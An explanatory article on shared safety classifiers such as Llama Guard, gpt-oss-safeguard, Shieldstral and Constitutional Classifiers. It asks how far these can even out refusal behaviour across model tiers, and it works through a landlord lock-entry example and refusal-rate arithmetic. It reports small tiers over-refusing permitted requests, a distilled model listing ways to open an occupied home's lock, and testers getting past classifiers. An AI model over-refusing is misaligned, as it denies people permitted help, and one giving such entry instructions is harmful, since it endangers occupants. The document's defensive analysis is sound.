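# Shared input and output safety classifiers as a way to equalize behavior across model tiers

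## Model tiers, refusals and shared safety classifiers

Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually sell each generation in several tiers that differ in size or price. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists versions of GPT-5 from "pro" down to "mini" and "nano". Anthropic's main Claude models are Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, in descending order of size and price. The developer normally writes one usage policy for the whole family and trains each model itself to refuse requests that the policy prohibits. The tiers still don't refuse the same requests, so a customer who switches from the large model to the small one to save money also gets a slightly different policy in practice. One remedy is a shared safety classifier, a separate component that reads the traffic of every tier and labels each request or answer as allowed or not allowed.

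Suppose a developer's policy tells its models to explain how locks work and to help people get back into their own property, but not to help anyone enter a home that someone else occupies. A user writes: "I'm a landlord. My tenant changed the lock and won't answer my messages. How do I get the door open without damaging it?" The flagship model explains that a landlord usually needs to give notice or get a court order, and suggests a locksmith for afterwards, but doesn't describe how to open the lock. The small version says only that it cannot help with breaking into a home. A third model, which the developer distilled by training a small model on a larger one's outputs, gives a numbered list of ways to open a pin lock. The first answer is roughly what the policy's author intended. The second withholds help that the policy permits, and the third explains how to get into an occupied home, which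 the policy forbids.

Real models diverge in similar ways. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the safety report released with the model, includes a test question in which a supposed medical student describes an emergency-medicine placement at great length and then asks which symptoms point to chemical exposure. Opus 4.6 answered with a teaching outline of the classic poisoning syndromes. The mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined and gave the elaborate backstory as one of its reasons for suspicion. The two models differ in generation as well as tier, so this comparison alone is weak evidence about the effect of size.

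The same system card has a fairer comparison, between three tiers of the 4.5 generation. Anthropic generated 5,000 harmless and 5,000 harmful prompts for each of 14 policy areas, then made them harder by adding long justifications and academic framing to the harmless prompts and disguising the intent of the harmful ones. Of the 70,000 harmless prompts, Opus 4.5 refused 0.83%, Haiku 4.5 refused 6.01% and Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.50%. The differences were much smaller on the harmful prompts, where Opus 4.5 gave a harmful response to 0.72%, Haiku 4.5 to 1.38% and Sonnet 4.5 to 1.60%. Anthropic calls the test experimental and ran it only in English. On its older set of plainer harmless prompts, in seven languages, the order was reversed, and Opus 4.5 refused more (0.83%) than Haiku 4.5 (0.26%) or Sonnet 4.5 (0.09%). Which tier is stricter therefore depends on the kind of request.

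### Why the tiers disagree

Each tier gets its own safety training. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and post-training then turns it into an assistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 describes post-training that includes reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback, in which people or another model judge answers and the training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. OpenAI gave all its GPT-5 models the same kind of safety training, called "safe-completions". But the same training applied to different networks does not produce the same boundary between answering and refusing. Each model generalizes from examples rather than looking the policy up in a list of rules, so two models can agree on every training example and still differ on the landlord example.

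Smaller models also seem to keep less of the nuance. Anthropic attributes the gap on the harder prompts to Sonnet 4.5's tendency to treat a very detailed justification as a possible attempt to fake legitimacy, while Opus 4.6 focused on the information the user wanted. A surface cue of that kind is presumably easier to learn than a judgment about what an answer would enable. Results with "extended thinking", in which the model reasons at length before it answers, give this some support. Refusals of the harder harmless prompts fell from 11.69% to 5.32% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 7.15% to 4.87% for Haiku 4.5, so these models could apparently make some of the missing judgments when they reasoned for longer. However, extended thinking also raised Haiku 4.5's rate of harmful responses from 0.95% to 1.81% of the harmful prompts.

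Size cannot be the whole explanation, though. Sonnet 4.5 is larger than Haiku 4.5 and refused more of the harder harmless prompts. Within the smallest tier, Haiku 3.5 refused 4.26% of ordinary harmless requests in Anthropic's 2025 test, including a question about which warning signs of radicalization parents should know, while its successor, Haiku 4.5, refused 0.02%. The small tier does not do worst in more recent figures either. Anthropic (2026) reports in its Transparency Hub that Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of a set of harmful coding requests, compared with 81.0% for the much more capable Opus 5.5. The developer's training choices seem to matter at least as much as parameter count.

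In distillation, the student model learns from a sample of the teacher's answers, which may contain little about refusing. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that evaluations of distilled models focus on whether the student kept the teacher's abilities and do not check what happened to its safety behavior. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), researchers distilled only harmless tasks into students that had already learned to refuse. The students got better at the tasks but also complied with more harmful requests, and the fixed wording that the researchers put around each training prompt made this worse. All of the paper's experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so the size of the effect under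 full training is uncertain.

Flaws in the teacher model may also make its students less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to make student models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. Only 3.1% of the jailbreaks in the test succeeded against the teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, yet the students became less safe than before. The paper suggests that distillation magnified small flaws in the teacher. That is plausible, but the paper also lists another possible cause, that the students forgot some of their earlier safety training.

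There are two reasons not to exaggerate the differences between tiers. First, models in the same family tend to behave alike. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many models, found that refusal behavior varied less within a family than between families, across several generations and sizes, and interpreted this as a sign that post-training goals matter more than scale. However, it compared few generations of each family, and its tests did not reach statistical significance (p = 0.07 and p = 0.14). Second, a model's output is partly random, so the same model can refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured this on four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and found highly unstable decisions on 6.7% to 12.0% of prompts, depending on the model. Three different answers to the landlord might therefore come from one model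 asked three times, so showing that two tiers differ requires comparing their refusal rates over many requests.

### Two places to enforce a policy

A developer can enforce its policy inside each model, through trained refusals, or around all of its models, through a shared classifier. Anthropic and OpenAI do both, and their safety reports assess the two separately. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking estimates how often the model's outputs would break the policy without the company's other safety measures. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) likewise reports how the model responds to harmful requests without its production safeguards. These safeguards can make a very large difference. Sonnet 5 reproduced 52.7% of the software vulnerabilities in a public test called CyberGym with safeguards off, and none with Anthropic's default mitigations on.

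The argument for a shared classifier is mainly that it is easier to administer. The developer implements a written policy in one component, as Meta did with Llama Guard and Anthropic with its Constitutional Classifiers, and can update every tier by changing that component once. To make the same change through refusals, the developer would have to retrain each model and test it for side effects. A classifier also does only this task, so the developer doesn't have to trade its accuracy against the model's coding skill, and distilling a new small model doesn't weaken it. The classifier can even come from a different company than the model it protects. *A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists several guard models (safety classifiers that are themselves language models), including ShieldGemma and WildGuard, as suitable for "any" larger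 model. Anthropic already shares classifiers across tiers in one field, chemical and biological misuse, where it released Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 with the protections it had used for Opus 5, including automated filters.

People who favor trained refusals argue first that a model can answer part of a borderline request, whereas a classifier can only label it yes or no. In another of Anthropic's tests, a user preparing safety training for cleaners asked at what ratios bleach and ammonia become hazardous. Opus 4.5 withheld the ratios, but told the user never to mix the two and that staff should leave at the first strong smell or irritation. A model can also take earlier messages into account. Opus 4.6 refused a user who kept rephrasing a request for fake social media accounts, then helped when the same user asked how to run an honest focus group. Anthropic was not entirely happy with this,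 since the advice might still have served the earlier plan. Finally, someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own machine gets its safety training but not the developer's classifier. Further training can weaken the refusals, as the distillation experiments show, but until someone does that they work wherever the model runs.

### Violation rate, recall and the other error rates

Comparing the two approaches requires separating the errors of a whole system from the errors of a classifier. Here, a system is everything between the user's request and the answer, either a model alone or a model with a classifier around it.

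The violation rate is the share of harmful test requests to which a system gives an answer that breaks the policy. OpenAI reports the reverse for GPT-5 as "not_unsafe", so a score of 99% on harmful requests means a violation rate of 1%. MLCommons, an industry consortium, counts violating responses across 12 categories of hazard in its AILuminate benchmark and grades each system against a reference system. A grade of "good" means 0.5 to 1.5 times as many violations as the reference. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a system refuses or blocks.

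A classifier gives each text a score, here between 0 and 1, and flags the text if the score is above a threshold the developer chooses. The threshold affects both the classifier's recall, which is the share of policy-breaking content it catches, and its false positive rate, which is the share of harmless content it flags.

The table applies these terms to 1,000 invented requests, 100 harmful and 900 harmless. For simplicity, every harmful request that the model does not refuse gets an answer that breaks the policy, and the classifier reads only the requests.

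| | Of 100 harmful requests | Of 900 harmless requests | Resulting rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone refuses | 90 | 18 | Violation rate 10%, false refusal rate 2% |
| Classifier flags, threshold 0.8 | 80 | 9 | Recall 80%, false positive rate 1% |
| Classifier flags, threshold 0.5 | 92 | 45 | Recall 92%, false positive rate 5% |

Lowering the classifier's threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 blocks 12 more harmful requests but also 36 more harmless ones. A model's own refusals involve a similar tradeoff. In Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 5, adding the claude.ai system prompt lowered the violation rate from 3.35% to 0.80% but raised the false refusal rate from 0.59% to 1.54%.

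Even with a false positive rate of 1%, most flags can be wrong if harmful requests are rare enough. In the table, one request in ten is harmful. If it were one in a thousand, a million requests would contain 1,000 harmful ones. With the threshold at 0.8, the classifier would catch 800 of them and flag 9,990 harmless requests, about twelve for every correct flag.

The table also doesn't show how well the model and the classifier would work together. Suppose the developer blocks every request the classifier flags at the threshold of 0.8. The combined system's false refusal rate is then between 2% and 3%, depending on how many of the 9 harmless requests the classifier flags would have been refused by the model anyway. The violation rate is far less certain. The model failed on 10 harmful requests, and a classifier that catches 80 of the 100 might catch all of those 10 or none of them. If the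 two make mistakes independently, the classifier catches about 8 of them and the violation rate drops from 10% to 2%. If both miss the same cleverly worded requests, the violation rate stays close to 10%.

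## How a written policy becomes one classifier

A shared classifier applies one policy to text from every model tier, so someone has to turn the written policy into a yes-or-no decision for each piece of text. A landlord asking how to open a lock that a tenant changed is a good test case for a rule against helping anyone enter an occupied home, because whether an answer breaks the rule depends on who is asking and about which door.

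### One request, from the input check to the release

The landlord's message goes first to an input classifier, which scores it together with any earlier messages. If the score is above the threshold, the system flags the request before any model answers it. This message should probably pass, since the policy permits several useful answers to it, including the flagship model's explanation of notice and court orders. The request then goes to the tier the customer chose. That model answers or refuses, a second check scores the response, and the system releases it if the score stays below the threshold.

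The policy is harder to apply to inputs because it forbids certain answers, and no answer exists yet. The input classifier can only judge what the request is likely to lead to. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) treats requests and answers as two separate classification tasks, because users mostly ask for information and models mostly supply it. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the model suggests stealing one from the zoo. Because the request is harmless, only a check on the answer can catch the problem.

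A developer can use either check or both. According to the Llama Guard 4 model card hosted by NVIDIA, an input check stops a harmful request before the protected model responds, while an output check gives the model a chance to handle the request safely and blocks the answer only if it fails. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering lowered the violation rate more than output filtering did, but also raised the overall refusal rate more. An output check therefore gives every tier more opportunity to answer well, but presumably also preserves more of the difference between tiers.

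Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, which complicates the second check. The system can hold the answer back until it is complete, or it can score the text as it appears. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an output classifier that scores the text after every token (a word or part of a word). The system stops the answer as soon as a score passes the threshold, but by then the user may have read the beginning. The software around the classifier also has to stop the answer promptly. While outside testers were trying to get past Anthropic's prototype, an implementation error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

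### Why the classifier should see the request as well as the answer

Suppose the model writes a numbered list of ways to open a pin lock. The policy permits this answer if the user is locked out of their own flat and forbids it if the user is the landlord. The answer could be identical in both cases, so an output classifier that reads only the answer has to give both the same score. It will either let the landlord's answer through or block the resident's, and more training data won't help because the answer doesn't show who the user is. An exchange classifier also reads the request, so it can label the two cases differently.

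Short answers have the same problem in a more extreme form, because a yes, a number or a choice between two options takes nearly all of its meaning from the question. "Wednesday, she works until six" sounds like somebody arranging a delivery, but it clearly breaks the policy as a reply to a landlord who has asked when he could get in without the tenant noticing.

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. Anthropic later replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier because the earlier system examined answers in isolation, according to both *Next generation constitutional classifiers* and the research paper on the newer system, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the new classifier more than halved human testers' successful attempts to get past the safeguards, but needed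 more computing power. These are the developer's own results from testers who were deliberately looking for gaps, so the improvement on ordinary traffic could be smaller or larger.

Llama Guard already assessed answers together with the user messages that prompted them. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* tells developers to include the user's message when Llama Guard assesses an answer, and to leave out the answer when it assesses the user's message. One model can therefore serve as both the input classifier and the exchange classifier, with only a small change to its instructions.

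### Llama Guard: the policy as a list of hazards

Inan and colleagues built the guard model Llama Guard by training Llama 2, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, on about three quarters of a set of 13,997 labeled requests and answers. They kept the rest for testing. The requests came from a public Anthropic dataset. Another of Meta's models wrote the answers, which included both compliant responses and refusals. Meta's in-house red team (staff who test models for weaknesses) labeled the requests and answers under six categories, such as "Criminal Planning" and "Sexual Content".

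Each time Llama Guard runs, its prompt contains a numbered list of hazard categories with descriptions, an instruction to assess either the user or the model, the conversation, and the required output format. Llama Guard, which is a language model, then generates "safe" or "unsafe" as the first word of its response. If the word is "unsafe", a second line names the violated categories. Because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the developer can also use the probability that the first token is "unsafe" as a score. If that probability is 0.91 and the developer's threshold is 0.8, the system flags the text. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page describes the same procedure for the third version.

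Inan and colleagues trained the model to use the list in the prompt, which would have little effect if the model had memorized its six categories. In some examples, they randomly removed categories that the text did not violate and kept the label. In others, they removed every category that the text did violate and changed the label to "safe". A text about making explosives was therefore "unsafe" under a list that included weapons and "safe" under a list that didn't. They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model couldn't memorize the format.

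Changing the categories in Llama Guard's prompt adapts it to a new policy to a degree. The Llama Guard paper reports a test on texts that OpenAI had labeled under its own, different categories. The metric was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if the classifier scores every violating text above every harmless one. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its original categories and 0.847 with OpenAI's. Adding descriptions and two to four examples per category raised the score to 0.872, slightly above the 0.856 of OpenAI's own moderation tool. Llama Guard did almost as well with its original categories as with OpenAI's, which suggests that the two policies overlap heavily and that much of the boundary between violating and harmless text is in the model's weights.

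People who build newer classifiers seem to share that view. OpenAI's guide to its own classifier groups Llama Guard with "prebaked" models that have fixed definitions, and a comparison table in Mistral's report on Shieldstral lists Llama Guard 4 as not adaptive. But Meta tells developers that they can rewrite the category descriptions to suit their product. Both positions are defensible, because an operator can change the text in the prompt, but Llama Guard will follow an unusual definition less reliably than one that resembles its training data.

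Llama Guard 3 and 4 kept the method but replaced the categories. Llama Guard 3 has 14 categories, based on the MLCommons hazard taxonomy, and covers eight languages. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and also reads images. Its categories run from S1, violent crimes, to S14, attempts to abuse the tools a model uses to run code.

With these default categories, Llama Guard would presumably label the distilled model's instructions to the landlord "unsafe" and "S2", the category for non-violent crimes, which includes burglary. The policy's author wanted the flagship model's answer, which told the landlord about notice periods and court orders. But category S6 covers specialized financial, medical or legal advice, so on a literal reading Llama Guard should flag that answer too. A developer whose models are supposed to discuss law and medicine would have to delete or rewrite S6. The default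 descriptions also don't mention people locked out of their own homes, because they cover what a model should not produce and contain almost nothing about what it may.

Llama Guard 4 misses many violations even in its own categories. The model card gives 69% recall and an 11% false positive rate on English text, and 43% recall and a 3% false positive rate on seven other languages. Meta measured these on its own test set, labeled under its own policy, so the figures exclude any further errors caused by differences between S1–S14 and a particular developer's rules.

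### Classifiers that take the policy at run time

Older classifiers are trained without the written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that people label thousands of examples under a policy, and the classifier infers the boundary from what the examples in each group have in common. If the policy changes, the developer needs new labels and has to retrain the classifier. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as an alternative. It takes a written policy and a text, reasons about how the policy applies to the text, and returns a label. Anyone can download the model, which comes in 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions.

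It is based on Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by giving it policies and texts and rewarding it when its label matched the judgment of human experts. The training was meant to teach it to apply policies in general, so that an operator can give it a policy it has never seen. OpenAI uses this flexibility when it launches a new model, starting with strict policies and relaxing them as it learns more about the actual risks.

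OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends that a policy have four parts. The sentence about locks might look like this:

| Part of the policy | Text for the landlord example |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Read the request and the answer. Return 1 if the answer breaks this policy and 0 if it does not. |
| Definitions | An occupied home is one where somebody other than the user currently lives. A tenant who has changed the lock still occupies the home. |
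| Criteria | 1: the answer gives a way to open the door of an occupied home, or helps plan an entry without the occupant's consent. 0: the answer explains how locks work, helps users into a home where they live, or explains how a landlord can get lawful access. |
| Examples | A landlord asks, and the answer explains notice and court orders: 0. A landlord asks, and the answer lists ways to open the lock: 1. A resident asks about her own front door, and the answer lists the same ways: 0. |

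The classifier gets this text as its instructions and the landlord's exchange as the material to judge. For the distilled model's answer, the classifier's reasoning should establish that a tenant lives in the home, that the answer gives ways to open the door, and that the first criterion therefore applies, which makes the label 1. The flagship model's answer gets a 0. The small model's overcautious refusal also gets a 0 because it doesn't help anyone enter a home, so the system will release it.

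Writing the policy out also exposes cases that the original sentence left open. If a model gives the landlord a general explanation of how a pin lock works, the answer might meet both criteria. Neither criterion covers a landlord who smells gas in the flat. OpenAI's guide advises operators to state which rule wins in a conflict, to send ambiguous cases to a person, and to avoid words such as "usually". It also relies heavily on examples close to the boundary. In its sample policy for teenagers, asking where to buy Benadryl, an allergy medicine, is allowed, but asking where to buy it for a viral challenge is a violation. The guide's sample spam policy gives every text two labels, one for whether it is spam and another for whether it asks for spam. "Write a sales blast message with 10 links" gets a violating label only on the second.

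The operator also chooses how much the classifier returns, from a single digit to a label with a rule number and a short reason. The reasons can help a reviewer find a badly written rule, but they aren't fully reliable. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the operator's policy.

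The same report has the most direct test of whether the model can follow several policies at once. OpenAI put multiple policies in the prompt and counted a text as correct only if every label was right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard got 46.3% of texts right and the smaller got 43.6%, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. The general model on which the larger classifier is based, gpt-oss-120b, got 32.5%, so the training clearly helped. The scores look poor partly because the test is strict. A classifier that judged each of seven policies correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all seven right on only 48% of texts. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies the test used, so the accuracy on a single policy can't be calculated. It does say that adding policies to a prompt causes a small but meaningful loss of accuracy, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good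 labeled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard.

In August 2026, the French AI company Mistral released Shieldstral, a much smaller model of this kind that has 3 billion parameters and reads both text and images. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) argues that no single set of categories can suit everyone, since the same text may be fine in a tool for cybersecurity researchers and harmful on a mental-health platform. The operator therefore writes the policy as a yes-or-no question. For the landlord, it could be "Does this answer help the user enter a home where someone else lives?" The prompt also contains the exchange and a general instruction, which can set the strictness and define terms such as "occupied".

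Shieldstral answers with one token and doesn't write out any reasoning. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe how the answer becomes a score. Before choosing a token, a language model gives each candidate a raw number called a logit. The system takes only the logits for "yes" and "no" and converts them into a number between 0 and 1:

score = exp(logit of "yes") / (exp(logit of "yes") + exp(logit of "no"))

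If the logits for the distilled model's answer were 2.0 for "yes" and 0.6 for "no", the score would be 0.80, and the system would flag the answer at the default threshold of 0.5. Equal logits would give a score of 0.5. Because the calculation involves no sampled reasoning, the same exchange should get essentially the same score each time, whichever tier wrote the answer. A reasoning classifier generates new reasoning on each run, so it could label a close case differently from one run to the next.

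Calvi and colleagues trained a small model to follow the question it is given, using about 54 million examples, many of which pair the same text with different questions. They had a language model rewrite a harmless text so that it violated one category but not a closely related one. The rewritten text appeared twice in training, with the answer "yes" to a question about the first category and "no" to a question about the second. A model that only learned to recognize unpleasant text would get half of these paired examples wrong.

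Training only on public data gave an F1 of 61.1% on a validation set with unfamiliar categories. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct, and is 100% only if both are perfect.) Adding the generated pairs raised F1 to 84.4%, and merging several trained versions of the model raised it to 88.7%. On the final test, Shieldstral scored 91.3%, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is almost seven times its size and was allowed to reason at length, scored 94.1%.

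However, the test is easier than a real policy in some respects. Language models wrote its texts, and the designers made the categories distinct so that each text belonged to exactly one. One item asks whether a text describes deliberate physical harm, and the classifier has to answer "yes" for an assault and "no" for a kidnapping. Getting both right shows that the classifier's answer depends on the question, but it is weaker evidence that the classifier can apply rules with exceptions, such as one that treats the same instructions differently depending on who lives behind the door. Because Shieldstral answers only the question it is given, an operator who asks only about physical violence should expect a "no" on a kidnapping plan. Covering a full content policy therefore takes either many questions or one very broad one.

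### Training a classifier from a constitution

In Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the developer uses the written policy to train the classifier before deployment. This policy, called a "constitution", lists in plain language what the classifier should block and what it should allow. In Sharma and colleagues' example for chemical weapons, the blocked content includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the allowed content includes listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. Without the allowed content, the classifier would learn to flag anything that mentions chemicals.

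Anthropic then uses the constitution to generate training data. A model that Anthropic has not trained to refuse writes requests for every category on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removes any accidental refusals. Anthropic then adds translated, paraphrased and disguised versions of the examples, and many ordinary harmless questions to reduce false positives. Finally, it trains language models on this data, starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the first prototypes and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku for the improved version.

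If Anthropic used this method for locks, the constitution might forbid "getting into a home that someone else occupies" and permit "getting back into one's own home" and "how locks work". The generating model would write hundreds of requests from landlords, former partners, locksmiths and people who had lost their keys, with good and bad answers to each. The classifier would be trained on these examples rather than on the constitution's text, so it would score an exchange with a landlord correctly only if the examples had taught it that a tenant counts as an occupant.

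The output classifier has to judge an answer that isn't finished, and its training reflects this. Sharma and colleagues added a small component that turns the language model's internal state at each token into a probability that the complete answer will be harmful. During training, every partial answer has the label of the whole. The quantity to minimize is:

loss = λ × (error in predicting the next token) + (sum over all positions of the error in predicting the label)

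The first term, weighted by λ, keeps the model competent at language. The second trains the classifier to recognize a harmful answer as early as it can. Many harmful and harmless answers begin with the same polite sentence, so the best prediction at that point is an uncertain one, and the score should rise only when the text shows signs of harm. In one variant, the classifier's prediction at each point is its highest score so far. This matches how the system operates, since it can't undo a decision to stop an answer, and the researchers found that it improved performance.

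Anthropic aimed these classifiers at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which are a small part of any usage policy. Within that part, a classifier can match the policy very closely because the developer writes the categories itself. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an openly available classifier, applies the idea to a much wider range of subjects, including fraud, disinformation and sexual content. Its constitution has 46 files, 29 on harmful subjects and 17 on harmless ones, divided into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. Each file on a harmful subject also describes related legitimate uses. The file on violence requires examples of figurative language, so that the classifier doesn't flag phrases like "dying for a coffee", but the file on weapons of mass destruction doesn't require them.

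### Changing the policy

Suppose the developer decides that landlords may get help opening a door in an emergency, such as a gas leak. How the developer implements this decision depends on where the classifier's policy is stored.

| Classifier | Where the policy is when the classifier runs | How the developer adds the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Partly in the category list, partly in the trained weights | Edit the description of S2, and train further if the classifier ignores the edit |
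| gpt-oss-safeguard | In the written policy in the prompt | Add a criterion and an example |
| Shieldstral | In the question and the instruction in the prompt | Reword the question or the definition |
| Constitutional Classifiers | In the trained weights | Edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain |

When Inan and colleagues adapted Llama Guard to ToxicChat, a public set of labeled chatbot requests, it did about as well with 20% of the training data as Llama 2 without Llama Guard's earlier training did with all of it. Retraining from a constitution takes longer than editing a prompt but is much quicker than asking people to label thousands of new examples. The same generated data can also train several kinds of classifier.

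Editing the prompt is fast, but any mistake in the new wording reaches every tier at once. The edit may also shift the scores on texts unrelated to gas leaks, and the old threshold would then no longer give the recall and false positive rate the developer chose it for. OpenAI's guide suggests first running a revised policy on sample content to see how the labels change. A developer that retrains a classifier has to run the same checks, so editing the prompt mostly saves the time needed for data generation and training.

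A classifier that reads its policy can in principle match the developer's own rules exactly, since the developer can paste them in. In practice, long policies make this difficult. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes category definitions that a language model reads in full for every conversation. The harassment definition alone runs to more than 300 lines because, according to the paper, removing any rule would leave some borderline case undecided. OpenAI says that gpt-oss-safeguard gives reasonable results with policies of about 10,000 tokens, but that early testing suggests 400 to 600 is the best range. The harassment definition is almost certainly longer than that, and it covers only one category. Developers who want detailed rules for many categories therefore have to split up the policy or train parts of it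 into the weights. OpenAI does some of each for biology and self-harm, where small trained classifiers pick out the relevant traffic and Safety Reasoner then evaluates it against a detailed written taxonomy.

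## How much of the difference between tiers a shared classifier removes

A shared classifier with high recall removes most of the percentage-point difference in violation rates between tiers. It doesn't change the ratio between those rates, and it leaves almost all of the difference in false refusals. These results come from short calculations that assume the classifier works equally well on every tier. Few published measurements test them, and the most useful ones are of models from 2024.

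### Violation rates

Suppose a developer sends the same harmful requests to every tier. Without a classifier, a tier has violation rate v. The developer then adds a classifier with recall r and blocks whatever it flags. Only the violating answers that the classifier misses still reach the user, and they are a share 1 − r of the total:

violation rate with the classifier = v × (1 − r)

If the small tier has a violation rate of 8%, the flagship has a rate of 2%, and the classifier's recall is 0.9, the rates fall to 0.8% and 0.2%. The gap shrinks from 6 percentage points to 0.6, but the small tier still violates four times as often as the flagship because the classifier divides both rates by ten.

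The gap between tiers matters more to a developer who wants to reduce total harm. Out of a million harmful requests, the small tier used to give 60,000 more policy-violating answers than the flagship, and now it gives 6,000 more, which solves most of that developer's problem. The ratio matters more to someone looking for the easiest model to misuse. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, that person would need an average of 125 attempts with the small tier and 500 with the flagship. Both numbers are ten times higher than before, but the small tier still takes a quarter as many attempts.

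How much of the difference a shared classifier removes depends heavily on its recall. The next table uses the same two tiers and includes the recall Meta measured for Llama Guard 4, which was 69% in English and 43% in seven other languages.

| Recall | Small tier | Flagship | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 8% | 2% | 6 points |
| 0.43 | 4.56% | 1.14% | 3.42 points |
| 0.69 | 2.48% | 0.62% | 1.86 points |
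| 0.90 | 0.80% | 0.20% | 0.60 points |
| 0.99 | 0.08% | 0.02% | 0.06 points |

A recall of 0.9 is optimistic for many openly available guard models. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guard models in many domains and found that their precision was consistently well above their recall, so their missed violations outnumbered their false alarms. Recall figures from public tests may also be too high. All ten guard models in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) were less accurate on new prompts than on those from public benchmarks, with drops ranging from 6.3% to 57.2%.

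The formula also implicitly assumes that the classifier's misses are independent of the tier's. Its r is the classifier's recall on the violating answers that a particular tier gives, but developers usually measure recall on a general collection of harmful text, much of which would come from requests that the tier refuses anyway. If the classifier catches 90% of all harmful requests but only half of those the small tier fails to refuse, the small tier's violation rate falls to 4% rather than 0.8%.

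### False refusals

The calculation for harmless requests is different because the classifier can only add refusals. If a tier has false refusal rate f and the classifier's false positive rate is p, the classifier wrongly blocks a share p of the harmless requests that the tier would have answered:

false refusal rate with the classifier = f + (1 − f) × p

With a false positive rate p of 1%, a small tier that refuses 10% of harmless requests ends up at 10.9%, and a flagship that refuses 3% ends up at 3.97%. The gap shrinks from 7 points to 6.93. In general, the classifier multiplies this gap by 1 − p, so it could only close the gap by blocking nearly every harmless request on every tier. A better classifier, with recall closer to 1 and a false positive rate closer to 0, closes more of the violation gap but less of the false refusal gap, because no classifier can undo a model's refusal.

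This formula also assumes independence, but the assumption has little effect here because an input classifier that flags 1% of harmless requests can add at most one percentage point to any tier's false refusal rate. The gap between tiers therefore can't change by more than one point in either direction.

For some model families, false refusals account for most of the difference between tiers. In Anthropic's harder test of the Claude 4.5 models, the tiers differed by less than one point on harmful prompts and by almost eight on harmless ones. The following table shows how a hypothetical classifier with a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 1% would change those results if its errors were independent of the models'.

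| | Opus 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate, measured | 0.72% | 1.38% | 1.60% | 0.88 points |
| Violation rate, calculated with classifier | 0.07% | 0.14% | 0.16% | 0.09 points |
| False refusal rate, measured | 0.8% | 6.0% | 8.5% | 7.7 points |
| False refusal rate, calculated with classifier | 1.8% | 6.9% | 9.4% | 7.6 points |

A customer who moved from Opus 4.5 to Sonnet 4.5 would notice about the same increase in refusals with the classifier as without it. Anthropic deliberately made these prompts difficult, so the gap in false refusals on ordinary traffic is presumably much smaller. All three models refused less than 1% of the company's plainer harmless prompts.

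### Agreement on individual requests

Two tiers can have the same refusal rate and still refuse different requests. A customer who moves an application between tiers may care more about whether each request gets the same treatment, which the refusal rate doesn't show.

An input classifier reads the request before any model does, so it makes the same decision whichever tier the customer chose. If it flags a share q of all requests, the tiers act alike on all of those. On the rest, they agree as often as they did before, a share a:

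agreement = q + (1 − q) × a

If the classifier flags 20% of the requests in a test set and the tiers agree on 85% of the others, they agree on 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.85, or 88%, of all requests. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer requests that a classifier would flag. If it flags 1%, agreement is 85.15%, which no customer could tell apart from 85%.

Even the 88% overstates what the classifier contributes, because the tiers may already have agreed on some of the flagged requests. If they agreed on a share b of them, the classifier raises total agreement by q × (1 − b). Most models refuse a blunt request for help with a burglary, so b is probably high for the requests that are easiest to flag. With q at 20% and b at 95%, agreement rises by one percentage point. An input classifier would make the tiers much more alike only if it flagged many requests on which they disagree, which are usually borderline.

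The landlord whose tenant changed the lock is one such case. His message should pass the input check, so each tier responds in its own way: the flagship explains notice and court orders, the small version refuses, and the distilled model lists ways to open the lock. An output classifier should block the list and release the other two responses. No tier then breaks the policy, which is an improvement, but the landlord gets useful information only from the flagship. If agreement just means that two models both answer or both withhold an answer, the classifier hasn't increased it, since the distilled model now agrees with the small version instead of the flagship. The formula doesn't apply to output classifiers because they judge a different text from each tier.

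### When recall differs between tiers

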